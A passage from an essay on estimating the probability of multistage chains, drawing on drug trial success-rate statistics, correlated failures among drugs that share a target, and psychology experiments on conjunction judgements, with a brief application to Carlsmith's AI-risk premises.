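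More recent figures are less complete. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health data company, reported in *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* that the Phase III success rate rose in 2024. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) says that industry-wide success rates stayed about the same in 2025.

Roland did find a difference among small companies. Their programmes that used AI, mostly to design the drug, succeeded in Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. The two groups had about the same success rate in Phase II, which suggests that the gain is real and that the extra drugs didn't simply fail one stage later. But the sample is small, and too few of these programmes have finished Phase III to tell whether more of them will win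 approval.

### Tracing whole programmes

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, tried to follow each drug programme along its whole path. Their data had 406,038 entries on trials of 21,143 compounds from 2000 to 2015. Each entry is a combination of a trial, a drug, a disease and a sponsor, so one trial can produce several entries. They reconstructed 41,040 development paths from the company-sponsored trials.

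Many programmes had gaps in their records. If a programme had reached Phase III but the database had no record of Phase II, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed Phase II and added the pass to the data. They assumed that a company had given up on a programme, and counted it as a failure, if nothing further happened within 360 days of the end of Phase I, 540 days of the end of Phase II, or 900 days of the end of Phase III. The Phase III limit was the longest, to leave time for the FDA's review. Programmes still within these limits counted as in progress.

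They compared two ways of calculating success rates from these paths:

- The phase-by-phase method, which most earlier studies used, counts only recorded phases. The Phase I rate is the number of programmes that have a Phase I record and moved on, divided by the number that have a Phase I record and a known outcome. The overall rate is the product of the phase rates.
- The path-by-path method adds the inferred passes to both the top and the bottom of each fraction. It doesn't get the overall rate by multiplying. Instead, it divides the number of approved programmes by the number that started and are no longer in progress.

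Leaving out unrecorded passes can make the approval rate look too low. Suppose 100 programmes enter Phase I, 50 reach Phase II, 20 reach Phase III and 10 win approval. The true phase rates are 50%, 40% and 50%, and the true overall rate is 10%. But suppose the database has no Phase I record for 20 of the 50 programmes that passed. The phase-by-phase method then counts only 30 passes among 80 programmes in Phase I, or 37.5%, and the product of the three rates drops to 7.5%. With the path-by-path method, researchers infer that the 20 programmes passed Phase I because they appear in Phase II, which restores the correct Phase I rate of 50% and overall rate of 10%.

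Unrecorded failures are harder to restore, because a programme that failed in Phase I never appears in a later phase. Suppose the database has also lost 20 of the 50 failures. The phase-by-phase method now gives 30 passes among 60 programmes, or 50%, which is right by luck. The path-by-path method restores the lost passes but not the lost failures, so it gives 50 passes among 80 programmes, or 62.5%, and overestimates the chance of approval.

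| Missing Phase I records | Overall rate, phase by phase | Overall rate, path by path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 20 passes | 7.5% | 10% |
| 20 passes and 20 failures | 10% | 12.5% |

Wong and colleagues prefer the path-by-path method for their main results. They argue that their records are relatively complete, since companies now have to register trials in advance if they want to publish in major journals. The two methods gave them very different answers:

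| | Phase by phase | Path by path |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 38.8% | 66.4% |
| Phase II to Phase III | about 30% | 48.6% |
| Phase III to approval | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Product of the three rates | 6.9% | 19.0% |
| Reported overall rate | 6.9% | 13.8% |

*Corrigendum* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) explains that a formatting problem in Excel caused errors in the original tables. At least one online copy still gives the path-by-path rate for Phase II as 58.3%, which is the rate for infectious diseases alone. Combining the paper's figures for the separate disease groups gives 48.6%. The same copy gives the phase-by-phase rate for Phase II as 38.2%, but only a rate of about 30% is consistent with the overall 6.9%.

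By Wong and colleagues' own formulas, the gap between 38.8% and 66.4% in Phase I implies that they inferred about 18,500 passes. That is 45% of all the programmes and two-thirds of those that passed, which is hard to reconcile with nearly complete records.

Some of these programmes probably never had a Phase I trial of their own, because a drug already shown to be safe in people with one disease can often start in Phase II for another. For the rest, the database must have missed a trial. It presumably missed some failed trials too, which would make 66.4% too high. Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only entries from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, and got results within 2.1 percentage points of the originals. This is reassuring about the choice of database, but both sources would miss a failed trial that nobody registered.

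### Programmes still in progress

The path-by-path rates multiply to 19.0%, but Wong and colleagues report an overall rate of 13.8%. At first sight this looks like a failure of the chain rule. The numbers of programmes behind each rate show what happened:

| | Programmes with a known outcome | Moved on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 41,040 | 27,250 | 66.4% |
| Phase II | 21,180 | 10,289 | 48.6% |
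| Phase III and review | 7,532 | 4,444 | 59.0% |

About 27,250 programmes moved on to Phase II, but only 21,180 have a known Phase II outcome. The other 6,070 were still in progress when the data ended in October 2015. About 2,760 more were still in Phase III or under review.

Wong and colleagues count all of these roughly 8,830 programmes as passes in the Phase I rate, but exclude them from the overall rate because it isn't yet known whether they will win approval. The overall rate is therefore 4,444 approvals out of about 32,210 programmes, or 13.8%.

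Leaving out the unfinished programmes lowers the overall rate. All of them had passed Phase I, so excluding them removes 8,830 passes from the starting group but no Phase I failures. The 19.0% rests on the assumption that unfinished programmes will do as well as the finished ones did in the same phase. If none of them were ever approved, the overall rate would be 4,444 out of 41,040, or 10.8%.

The chain rule works if every rate refers to the same programmes. Of the 32,210 programmes no longer in progress, 57.2% passed Phase I. Of those, 40.9% passed Phase II, and 59.0% of the programmes that passed Phase II won approval. These three rates multiply to 13.8%, which is the share of the 32,210 that won approval.

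Wong and colleagues say that the two methods should agree if no phase records are missing, but this is true only if no programmes are still in progress in the later phases. *Part 1*, a follow-up study of cancer drugs by Wong, Siah and Lo, warns that path-by-path rates don't multiply to the overall rate. Its three phase rates are 65.0%, 38.0% and 24.1%. Their product is 6.0%, but the overall rate is 3.3%.

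Unfinished programmes can matter even more in smaller studies. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* covers 261 cancer drugs first tested in people in the United States between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 27 had been approved, 7 had been dropped, and the other 227 were still in development or had an unknown status. The success rate is 10% if the 227 count as failures and 79% if they are left out. The 79% is surely far too high, because companies have much more reason to announce an approval than to announce that they have dropped a drug.

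Statisticians can estimate what will happen to unfinished programmes from the progress of the others, but the estimates are often imprecise. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* followed 113 drug combinations, only two of which had won approval when the researchers collected their data. They estimated that 12.4% would eventually win approval, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 25.5%.

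### Moving the boundary between phases

Some choices about stage boundaries change the stage rates without changing the overall likelihood of approval. Wong and colleagues treat Phase III and the FDA's review as a single step. Combining those two steps in BIO's figures replaces the rates of 57.8% and 90.6% with a single rate of 52.4%, and the likelihood of approval stays at 7.9%.

Likewise, changing the definition of a pass can change a stage's rate but not the overall rate. In Wong and colleagues' data, 81% of Phase II trials ran to completion, but far fewer than 81% of programmes went on to Phase III, because many companies stopped after seeing the results. If a researcher defined passing Phase II as completing the trial, the Phase II rate would be much higher, but the company's decision to continue would have to be counted as another stage.

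Combined trials cause more problems. Companies sometimes run Phases I and II as one trial, which Wong and colleagues count as Phase II. Suppose 20 typical programmes of the 100 in the example combine the two phases, and four of them reach Phase III. Of the other 80, which run the phases separately, 40 pass Phase I and 16 reach Phase III.

The phase-by-phase method gives a Phase I rate of 40 out of 80, or 50%, and a Phase II rate of 20 out of 60, or 33%. With a 50% chance in Phase III, the product is 8.3%, although the true overall rate is still 10%. The product is wrong because the Phase II rate is no longer conditional on passing Phase I, since a third of the programmes in it had never passed a separate Phase I. The path-by-path method gives those 20 programmes an inferred Phase I pass, which raises the Phase I rate to 60%. That figure doesn't describe any real Phase I trial, but the product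 is the correct 10%.

Schuhmacher and colleagues criticise the phase-by-phase method for missing combined and skipped phases, which they say have become more common in the past decade. For example, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab went straight from Phase I to Phase III. Wong and colleagues count a skipped phase as a pass, since companies tend to skip Phase II only when the Phase I results are very good. This keeps the overall approval rate correct, but it makes the Phase II success rate look higher than it is for drugs that go through Phase II.

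### One drug or one disease

Changing the unit of counting changes the overall success rate as well as the stage rates. If a company tests ten drugs against three diseases each, and four of the 30 programmes succeed, each with a different drug, the success rate is 13% per programme and 40% per drug. An investor deciding whether to fund one programme needs the first figure, while someone asking whether a new drug will work against any disease needs the second.

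Hay and colleagues, in a 2014 study that Wong and colleagues use for comparison, found a likelihood of approval of 10.4% when they counted every disease separately, and 15.3% when they counted only each drug's lead indication, the disease for which its development is most advanced. All the phase rates were also higher for lead indications. This is partly because the lead isn't always the disease the company started with. If the first one fails, another can replace it, so which disease counts as the lead depends partly on which programmes did well.

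Wong and colleagues found a similar gap with the path-by-path method, with approval rates of 13.8% for all diseases and 21.6% for lead indications. The relative gap was much larger for cancer, at 3.4% and 11.4%. Companies often try the same cancer drug against many kinds of tumour, and most of those attempts fail even if one succeeds.

Schuhmacher and colleagues counted drugs directly instead of multiplying phase rates. They found that 18 large companies tested 2,092 drugs between 2006 and 2022 and won first approvals for 274, or 13.1%. The paper's headline figure is 14.3% because it averages the companies' individual rates, so Novo Nordisk, with 6 approvals from 29 drugs, counts as much as Pfizer, with 27 from 234.

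Both figures are close to the 15.3% that Hay and colleagues got by multiplying the rates for lead indications. This is some evidence that multiplication gives about the right answer. It isn't a strict test, because the two studies cover different companies and years, and Schuhmacher and colleagues didn't follow a fixed group of drugs to the end. Some of the 274 had entered trials before 2006, and some of the 2,092 were still in trials in 2022.

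The measured approval rate also depends on which drugs are included in a category. Wong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of programmes for rare diseases led to approval, while an earlier study using Biomedtracker data found 25.3%. The earlier study left out rare cancers and used the phase-by-phase method. Without cancers, Wong and colleagues' figure rises to 13.6%.

Phase rates can also come from groups that barely overlap. Wong and colleagues looked at trials that used biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as a genetic mutation, to choose suitable patients. These trials succeeded 44.5%, 38.6% and 60.2% of the time in the three phases. Multiplying those rates gives 10.3%, compared with 5.5% for trials without biomarkers. Each rate may be accurate for the trials it covers, but the product describes programmes that used biomarkers in every phase, and only 7.1% of the programmes that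 used biomarkers did that.

These choices produce a wide range of success rates. *Need for NAMs*, a review of more than half a century of drug development failures, gathered clinical failure rates since 1963 from 25 publications. *Six decades of evidence*, a reply to a critic of that review, puts them at roughly 80% to 91% since the 1960s, so about 9% to 20% of drugs succeeded. In Wong and colleagues' single database, the success rate ranges from 6.9% to 21.6%, depending on the method and the unit. Someone comparing success rates from two decades could easily mistake a change in counting method for a change in how often drugs succeed.

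The gap between the approval rate per programme and the rate per drug also depends on how often the programmes for one drug fail together. A drug with a 10% chance of approval for each of three diseases has a 27% chance of at least one approval if the results are independent, but only 10% if the programmes all succeed or fail together. Similarly, the total risk from several routes to a disaster depends on whether the routes share a cause.

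## Drug trials: which failures go together

Several of a drug's trials can depend on the same fact. For example, a drug that has no effect on the disease will probably fail in Phase III even if it gets through Phase II by luck. Different drugs can also fail for a shared reason, such as a mistaken theory of what causes the disease. Dependence between phases affects one drug's chance of approval, while dependence between drugs leaves that chance unchanged but makes it more likely that a whole group will fail.

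### What the industry average hides

Cancer drugs fail far more often than other drugs. Conter and Ion, in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, put the approval rate at 8.4% for cancer programmes and 20.8% for all programmes, compared with 3.4% and 13.8% in Wong and colleagues' data. Conter and Ion's rates are higher partly because they count a programme as a success if it won approval in any one of the United States, the European Union and Japan. Splitting their figures into cancer and everything else gives this:

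| | Cancer | Other diseases | All programmes | Cancer's share of programmes entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 64% | 74% | 71% | 30% |
| Phase II | 29% | 53% | 47% | 27% |
| Phase III and approval | 45% | 67% | 63% | 17% |
| Phase I to approval | 8.4% | 26% | 20.8% | |

An investor who gave every programme a 20.8% chance of approval would be right on average across the usual mix of programmes. But the investor would overestimate the chance for each cancer programme by a factor of 2.5 and underestimate it for the others by about a fifth. The chain rule holds for cancer drugs, for other drugs and for all of them together, so the error comes from using the overall average for a drug whose disease is known.

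In the same figures, the difference between cancer and other diseases hardly biases a simple product of the success rates for the whole industry. Cancer programmes make up 30% of those entering Phase I but only 17% of those entering Phase III, because so many fail in Phase II. If they made up 30% at every phase, the three success rates for all programmes would be 70.6%, 46.1% and 60.1%, which multiply to 19.6%, slightly below the true 20.8%. The difference still matters a lot for valuing a single drug.

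But this captures only a difference that people can see before the trials. Hidden differences between drugs, above all in whether they work, could make the results of different phases much more strongly correlated.

Multiplying Wong and colleagues' success rates for each phase also gives a figure nearly twice as high for trials that used biomarkers to choose patients as for other trials. Some of this gap may come from the diseases rather than the biomarkers, because a company can only select patients this way if it already understands something about how the disease works.

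Genetic evidence is a better guide to why some drugs succeed. Most drugs act on a particular molecule in the body, called the target. If people born with an unusual version of the target's gene are more or less likely to get a disease, that is evidence that the target helps cause it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, looked at 29,476 pairings of a target with a disease. Those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it.

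Only about 5% of the pairings now in trials have genetic support. If the average chance of approval is 10%, a 2.6-fold difference implies a chance of about 24% for programmes with genetic support and 9% for the rest. The industry average is therefore nearly right for most programmes but much too low for the few with genetic support.

Researchers discovered most of this genetic evidence after the programmes had started, so companies probably weren't just putting more effort into the supported ones. Minikel and colleagues also compared diseases for which companies had tried the same drug. The odds of getting to a later phase were 82% higher for the diseases with genetic support. Since the drug is the same in each comparison, its chemistry can't explain the difference.

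### Does Phase II predict Phase III?

Genetic support had the largest effect in Phases II and III and the smallest in Phase I in most of the disease areas that Minikel and colleagues studied. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* has similar results for one strong kind of genetic evidence, variants that probably damage the target protein. Success rates for targets with that evidence were 1.20 times as high in Phase I, 1.26 times as high in Phase II and 2.07 times as high in Phase III.

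This fits what the phases test. Safety in Phase I depends heavily on the drug's chemistry, while effectiveness in Phases II and III depends on whether the target matters to the disease, so a drug with the wrong target faces the same problem in both later phases.

It is harder to say how much a Phase II pass should raise confidence in a particular drug. In Conter and Ion's data, 63% of the programmes that passed Phase II were later approved, ranging from 45% for cancer drugs to 80% for hormonal drugs. But companies rarely run Phase III trials on drugs that failed Phase II, so nobody knows how many of those would have succeeded. The 63% could therefore mean that Phase II is very informative or that Phase III is fairly easy to pass.

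Comparing disease areas gives some indirect evidence. Across the 15 areas in Conter and Ion's data, the success rates for Phases II and III have a correlation of 0.70, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation between Phases I and II is only 0.35. One would expect this pattern if Phases II and III tested the same property.

However, much of both correlations comes from cancer. Without it, they drop to 0.35 for Phases II and III and to about zero for Phases I and II. With only 14 areas left, a correlation of 0.35 could easily be chance. The genetic results are stronger evidence, because they come from thousands of programmes and concern a specific reason for the later phases to succeed or fail together.

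### AI-discovered drugs

If Phase I tests something different from Phase II, a new method could improve one without improving the other. Drugs discovered with AI can be used to check this. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that these drugs succeeded in Phase I 80–90% of the time, well above the historical average. In Phase II they succeeded about 40% of the time, close to some estimates of the historical average.

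These rates are based on small numbers. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues identified 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 21 out of 24 had succeeded in Phase I and 4 out of 10 in Phase II. Standard 95% confidence intervals are 69% to 96% for Phase I and 17% to 69% for Phase II. The Phase I interval lies above the usual historical range of 40–65%, but the Phase II interval is too wide to show whether AI raised the success rate, lowered it or had no effect.

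Whether the 40% in Phase II looks like an improvement also depends on the baseline. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29%, but it looks slightly disappointing against the 47% in Conter and Ion's data.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the most natural explanation for the split. AI methods have become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, which helps in Phase I. They haven't yet become much better at identifying which targets matter to a disease, and success in Phase II depends on that.

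One example is BEN-2293, an eczema cream whose target BenevolentAI picked using AI. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that the cream met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but didn't reduce itching or inflammation enough. Other drugs fail on safety. Schrödinger, another company that designs drugs by computer, dropped a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in Phase I.

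Andreas Bender and colleagues think AI may deserve less credit for the Phase I results. According to the summary in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they argue that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. This seems plausible, but well-understood biology should also help in Phase II. If AI companies mostly choose proven targets, an ordinary Phase II success rate is a rather weak result.

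A higher pass rate in Phase I can raise the overall approval rate even if nothing else improves, but only if the extra drugs that get through are any good. BIO's rates of 52.0% for Phase I and 28.9% for Phase II imply that 15% of drugs pass both. Suppose AI raises the Phase I rate to 87.5%. There are then three possibilities for Phase II:

- If every extra drug that passes Phase I fails Phase II, the Phase II rate falls to 17% and the share passing both stays at 15%.
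- If the extra drugs are as good as the usual ones, the Phase II rate stays at 29% and the share passing both rises to 25%.
- If AI also leads to better targets, the Phase II rate rises above 29%.

If ten drugs each had a 17% chance of success, four or more would succeed only about 8% of the time, compared with 32% of the time if each had a 29% chance. So the early results are mild evidence against the idea that AI only postpones failure, but they can't show whether AI improves the choice of targets.

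Roland's 2026 figures for small companies show the same split between the two phases. Roland's team checked that AI had played a part in each programme instead of relying on companies' claims, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves fewer programmes to compare.

A separate count by Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, shows how little data there is. According to IntuitionLabs, they found 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. By December 2025, 60 of these had completed Phase I and only 8 had completed Phase II, though not necessarily successfully. Jayatunga and colleagues had already counted 10 Phase II results, so the two teams must have used different definitions.

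Forecasts of the overall benefit depend on results in the later phases. According to ProMarket, the 2024 analysis assumed that AI-discovered drugs would do as well in Phase III as other drugs have. With BIO's rates for the later stages, a Phase I success rate of 87.5% would raise the likelihood of approval from 7.9% to 13%. That calculation is valid only if the higher Phase I rate doesn't change the quality of the drugs entering Phase II. If all the extra drugs that passed Phase I failed later, the likelihood of approval would still be 7.9%.

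### Drugs that share a target

A wrong theory about a target affects every drug that acts on it. Conter and Ion counted 47,546 drugs with a recorded target but only 3,464 different targets, or nearly 14 drugs per target. Among drugs entering Phase I in the same year, the average rose from just over one drug per target in 1998 to two in 2023.

Conter and Ion tested whether drugs with the same target succeed and fail together by comparing each programme's outcome with the approval rate of the other drugs aimed at its target. They used 30,546 observations and left out targets with only one drug. When the approval rate of the other drugs was one percentage point higher, the programme's chance of approval was 0.94 points higher. This rate explained 20.5% of the variation in outcomes. Adding the disease area, the family of the target and the way the drug works raised the figure only to 21.2%.

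That is a strong relationship, but some of it comes from companies copying success. At least nine approved cancer drugs block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that hold back the immune system. Conter and Ion note that many developers made very similar molecules after early trials had shown the approach worked, so they already knew their chances were good. Their later approvals add to the measured correlation, but are not evidence of how closely drugs' outcomes are correlated while their target is still unproven.

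This uncertainty matters more than it used to because unproven targets have become more common. In trials that began in 2023, 65% of the drugs had a target for which no drug had yet been approved, up from 32% in 1993.

Conter and Ion's example of a shared failure is a group of 16 drugs that block the insulin-like growth factor 1 receptor, a protein involved in cell growth. Companies tested these drugs in 183 trials, mostly hoping to slow tumour growth. Conter and Ion say that all the trials failed and conclude that the theory behind the target was wrong. That conclusion applies to cancer but not to every use of the drugs, because the FDA approved one of them, teprotumumab, for a thyroid-related eye disease in 2020.

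Even for cancer, the 16 failures are weaker evidence than they look, because most cancer drugs fail anyway. If each drug had an independent 8.4% chance of success, the average for cancer programmes, all 16 would fail about 25% of the time. Conter and Ion's comparison across thousands of drugs is much better evidence that drugs with the same target tend to fail together.

### Ten drugs and one theory

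Shared failures don't make any single drug less likely to succeed, but they can greatly increase the risk for someone who depends on several drugs. Suppose a fund owns ten drugs. Each acts on a target that has a 20% chance of being the right one. A drug with the right target has a 50% chance of approval, and a drug with the wrong target has none. Each drug therefore has a 10% chance, and the fund should expect one approval on average. The chance that it gets none depends on how many targets the ten drugs share:

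| Targets | Drugs per target | Average number of approvals | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 65% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 80% |

With a single target, the fund gets nothing whenever the target is wrong, and adding more drugs barely helps. Even with a hundred drugs, there would still be an 80% chance that all of them failed. But a shared target also makes a big success more likely. The fund gets three or more approvals 19% of the time if all ten drugs share a target, compared with 7% if each has its own.

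Conter and Ion ran a similar comparison with real outcomes. For each year from 1998 to 2013, they built thousands of imaginary portfolios of 20 drugs that had started trials that year. In one version they picked drugs at random, and in the other they picked targets at random and took every drug aimed at each target until they had 20. They measured the number of approvals per billion dollars spent on trials. In every year, the standard deviation of this number, a measure of how widely the results spread, was between 11% and 52% higher when they picked whole targets.

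The increase was modest because most targets had only one or two new drugs in any given year. A fund that specialised in one target would be much worse off than these portfolios.

They also argue that the average pair of drugs has become less correlated over time because the number of targets has grown. Their evidence is that the number of approvals now varies less between randomly picked portfolios. But random picks from a fixed list of outcomes are nearly independent, even if many drugs on the list failed for the same reason. In 2013, a portfolio of 20 random drugs had 3.41 approvals on average, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2.85. Twenty independent drugs with the same average would have a variance of 2.83. The two variances were just as close in 1998, at 4.79 and 4.80. The variance fell because approvals became rarer, so the fall isn't evidence about correlation.

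### When money runs out

Drugs with nothing scientific in common can still fail together if investors stop funding them. In 2000, lack of funding accounted for 2.2% of the US trials that sponsors ended early. By 2023, it accounted for 7.8%. Conter and Ion found that the share was higher when investors were pessimistic about stocks, when few companies were going public, and when investors expected volatile prices. The upward trend alone explained 55% of the variation from year to year. Adding the three measures of market conditions raised this to 83%, though the exact figure is unreliable with only 24 years of data.

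Small companies are more exposed to this risk. They usually pay for trials by selling shares, while the 20 largest drug companies can use the profits from drugs they already sell. Large companies end more trials for other business reasons, such as a change of priorities.

The effect on drug development as a whole is probably small. Lack of funding accounts for only about 4% of the early endings for which Conter and Ion knew the reason, and most trials run to completion. But a shortage of money affects drugs of every kind at once, whatever phase they are in, whereas a bad target affects one group of drugs whenever companies test them. A long shortage can also threaten the same drug in two phases.

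### Which stages should move together?

The drug evidence suggests a way to examine other multistage estimates. For each pair of stages, a forecaster can ask whether both depend on the same fact, and how much that fact would change the chance of each. Phases II and III both depend on whether the target matters to the disease, so evidence that it does should raise the estimates for both. A well-designed molecule improves the odds in Phase I but changes them little in Phase II.

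In Carlsmith's argument about AI, the third premise (that safe systems are much harder to build) and the fourth (that some deployed systems seek power and do great damage) both depend largely on how hard AI is to control. So someone who doubts the third premise should give the fourth a much higher probability when they assume the third is true. The second premise, about incentives, depends more on economics. Knowing that the incentives are strong is much less help in judging how hard the systems are to control, although companies under commercial pressure might take less care.

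## Experiments on how people judge chains of events

Drug records can help a forecaster work out which stages share a cause, but someone still has to estimate each stage's probability. Yudkowsky expects those estimates to be too close to 50%, which would make the product too low. The best-known experiments on chains of events found the opposite error, that people tend to overestimate the probability of a whole chain when they judge it all at once. This is the main argument for estimating the stages separately and multiplying.

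### Judging the whole chain at once

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between gambles. In one, they won if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. In another, they had to draw red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is 0.9^7, or 48%, but most people preferred it to the 50% gamble. In a third, they won if at least one of seven draws was red, from a bag with only 10% red marbles. The chance of that is 52%, but most people preferred the 50% gamble.

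The usual explanation is that people start from the chance on a single draw, here 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. Gneezy, in *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, found that the same habit can also lead people to underestimate the chance of success. Suppose a gambler wins a dollar 55% of the time and loses a dollar otherwise. After 99 rounds, the gambler has about an 84% chance of being ahead. In problems like this, Gneezy's subjects gave long-run estimates close to the odds for a single round.

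Bar-Hillel's gambles don't show how large the error is, because someone who prefers a 48% chance to a 50% one may have misjudged the odds by only two points. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, instead asked people to estimate the probability of combinations of three independent events. Fewer than half of the respondents consistently rated the combination as no more likely than its least likely part. Even those who did overestimated the probability of the least likely combinations.

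Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students 40 marbles from each of five boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, or certain kinds from both of two boxes. Compared with the known frequencies, their estimates were on average 3 percentage points too high for one box and 18 points too high for two. After seeing another 40 marbles from each box, the students were better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely, but their estimates for two boxes were still 17 points too high.

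Many of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. Nilsson and colleagues assumed a weight of 80% on the lower probability. By that rule, chances of 50% and 80% combine to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%, when the correct answer is 40%. Of the 19 students whose first-round answers were consistent enough to analyse, 14 gave answers that fitted this rule better than multiplication.

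In a second experiment with 41 students, about half could see their own estimates for each box while they judged the pairs. Seeing them reduced the average error from 20 points to 8. But in the last round, 6 of the 20 students who could see their estimates still rated a pair as more likely than its less likely part more than 90% of the time. So writing down the stage probabilities helps, but the forecaster also has to multiply them.

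These experiments tested only how people combine probabilities. The draws were independent, so participants did not have to estimate how success at one stage changes the chance of success at the next.

### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, and 85% of the students chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

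Experts made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. When the list included both an unusual symptom and that symptom combined with a typical one, the physicians ranked the combination higher 91% of the time.

They also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average answer of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations that year. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could come about.

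The conjunction fallacy doesn't appear in every version of this experiment. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. Those asked about bank tellers said 10 on average, and those asked about feminist bank tellers said 19. But the fallacy didn't appear when the same people read about James, a rebellious craftsman from a bohemian family. They thought 18 in 100 people like James would be Republicans and 15 would be Republican artists.

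People seem to misjudge the marbles and the stories for different reasons. With marbles, their estimate for the chain stays too close to their estimates for its parts. With stories, an added detail makes the whole story sound more plausible. In both cases, people who judge the chain directly rate it too likely compared with its parts. Multiplying prevents the fallacy, because a product of probabilities can't be higher than any of the numbers in it.

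Tversky and Kahneman also suggest why questions about separate stages might suit people. They think it is more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are to occur together. The chain rule uses the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, which is the first kind of judgement.

### What noise does to six likely stages

Multiplying helps only if the probability estimates for the stages are good. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) notes that many studies have found that people underestimate the probability of likely events and overestimate the probability of unlikely ones. It shows that random errors could produce this pattern even in someone who otherwise follows the laws of probability.

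In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by counting the remembered episodes in which it happened, with a small chance, d, of misreading each episode. Suppose the event happened in 95 of 100 episodes and d is 10%. On average, the person correctly counts 85.5 of the 95 and wrongly counts 0.5 of the other 5, for an estimate of 86%. The estimate is below 95% because, although every episode is equally likely to be misread, the event happened in far more episodes than it didn't, so more are missed than wrongly counted.

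In general, if the true probability is P, the average estimate is:

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP

The estimate is correct on average when P is 50%, too high below that and too low above it.

If six stages each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the chance that all six happen is 0.95^6, or 74%. A forecaster who misreads 10% of episodes (d = 10%) gives each stage 86%, and the product is 40%. If d is 25%, the value Costello and Watts used in a simulation, each estimate falls to 72.5% and the product to 15%.

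If the same forecaster judged the whole chain as a single event, the noise would affect the estimate only once. The table shows the average results for both methods, with d at 10%:

| True chance of each stage | True chance of all six | Multiplying six noisy estimates | One noisy estimate of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 40% | 69% |
| 80% | 26% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
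| 20% | 0.006% | 0.03% | 10% |

So with the same noise, multiplying is worse than estimating the outcome directly when every stage is very likely, but better when the stages have even or low odds. A direct estimate of a very rare outcome is far too high in this model, because d sets a lower limit on it.

The last column favours direct judgement because it assumes that people make none of the errors found with marbles and stories. A forecaster who averaged the six noisy estimates, as many of the students in Basel seemed to do with two, would estimate the chain's probability at 86%. That is 12 points too high, but closer to the true 74% than the 40% from multiplying.

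Nilsson and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how strong the pull is. Two of their boxes contained 95% solid marbles, and the students' average estimate for each was about 83%. Six stages at 83% each multiply to 33%. The students had just watched the marbles come out of the boxes, which is much better evidence than anyone has about AI catastrophe.

It is less clear that random noise is the cause. Costello and Watts tested the model on a rule of probability: the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both, minus the chance of at least one, must equal zero. In the model, each of the four estimates is biased, but the biases cancel. When they put people's estimates into the formula, the result was close to zero on average. However, Costello and Watts (2016) acknowledge in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that the averaging rule makes the same prediction.

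The two theories also have opposite problems with the conjunction fallacy, whose rate in one set of experiments ranged from 10% to 85%. Under the original noise model, nobody should commit it more than half the time. Under the averaging rule, even with some noise added, people should commit it at least half the time. Costello and Watts can explain the high rates by changing the noise model, for example by allowing more noise for combinations than for single events. Nilsson and colleagues found another problem for the noise model: students with less consistent estimates didn't commit the fallacy more often. But with only 29 students, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

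Whatever its cause, the pull towards the middle matters for a multistage estimate. But its size probably depends on the subject and the person, so assuming that d is 10% is not a reliable way to correct an AI forecast.

### Revising later stages too little

Costello and Watts' model doesn't cover conditional probabilities. But they point out that researchers first noticed the pull towards the middle in studies of how people revise their estimates after seeing new data. People moved their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough.

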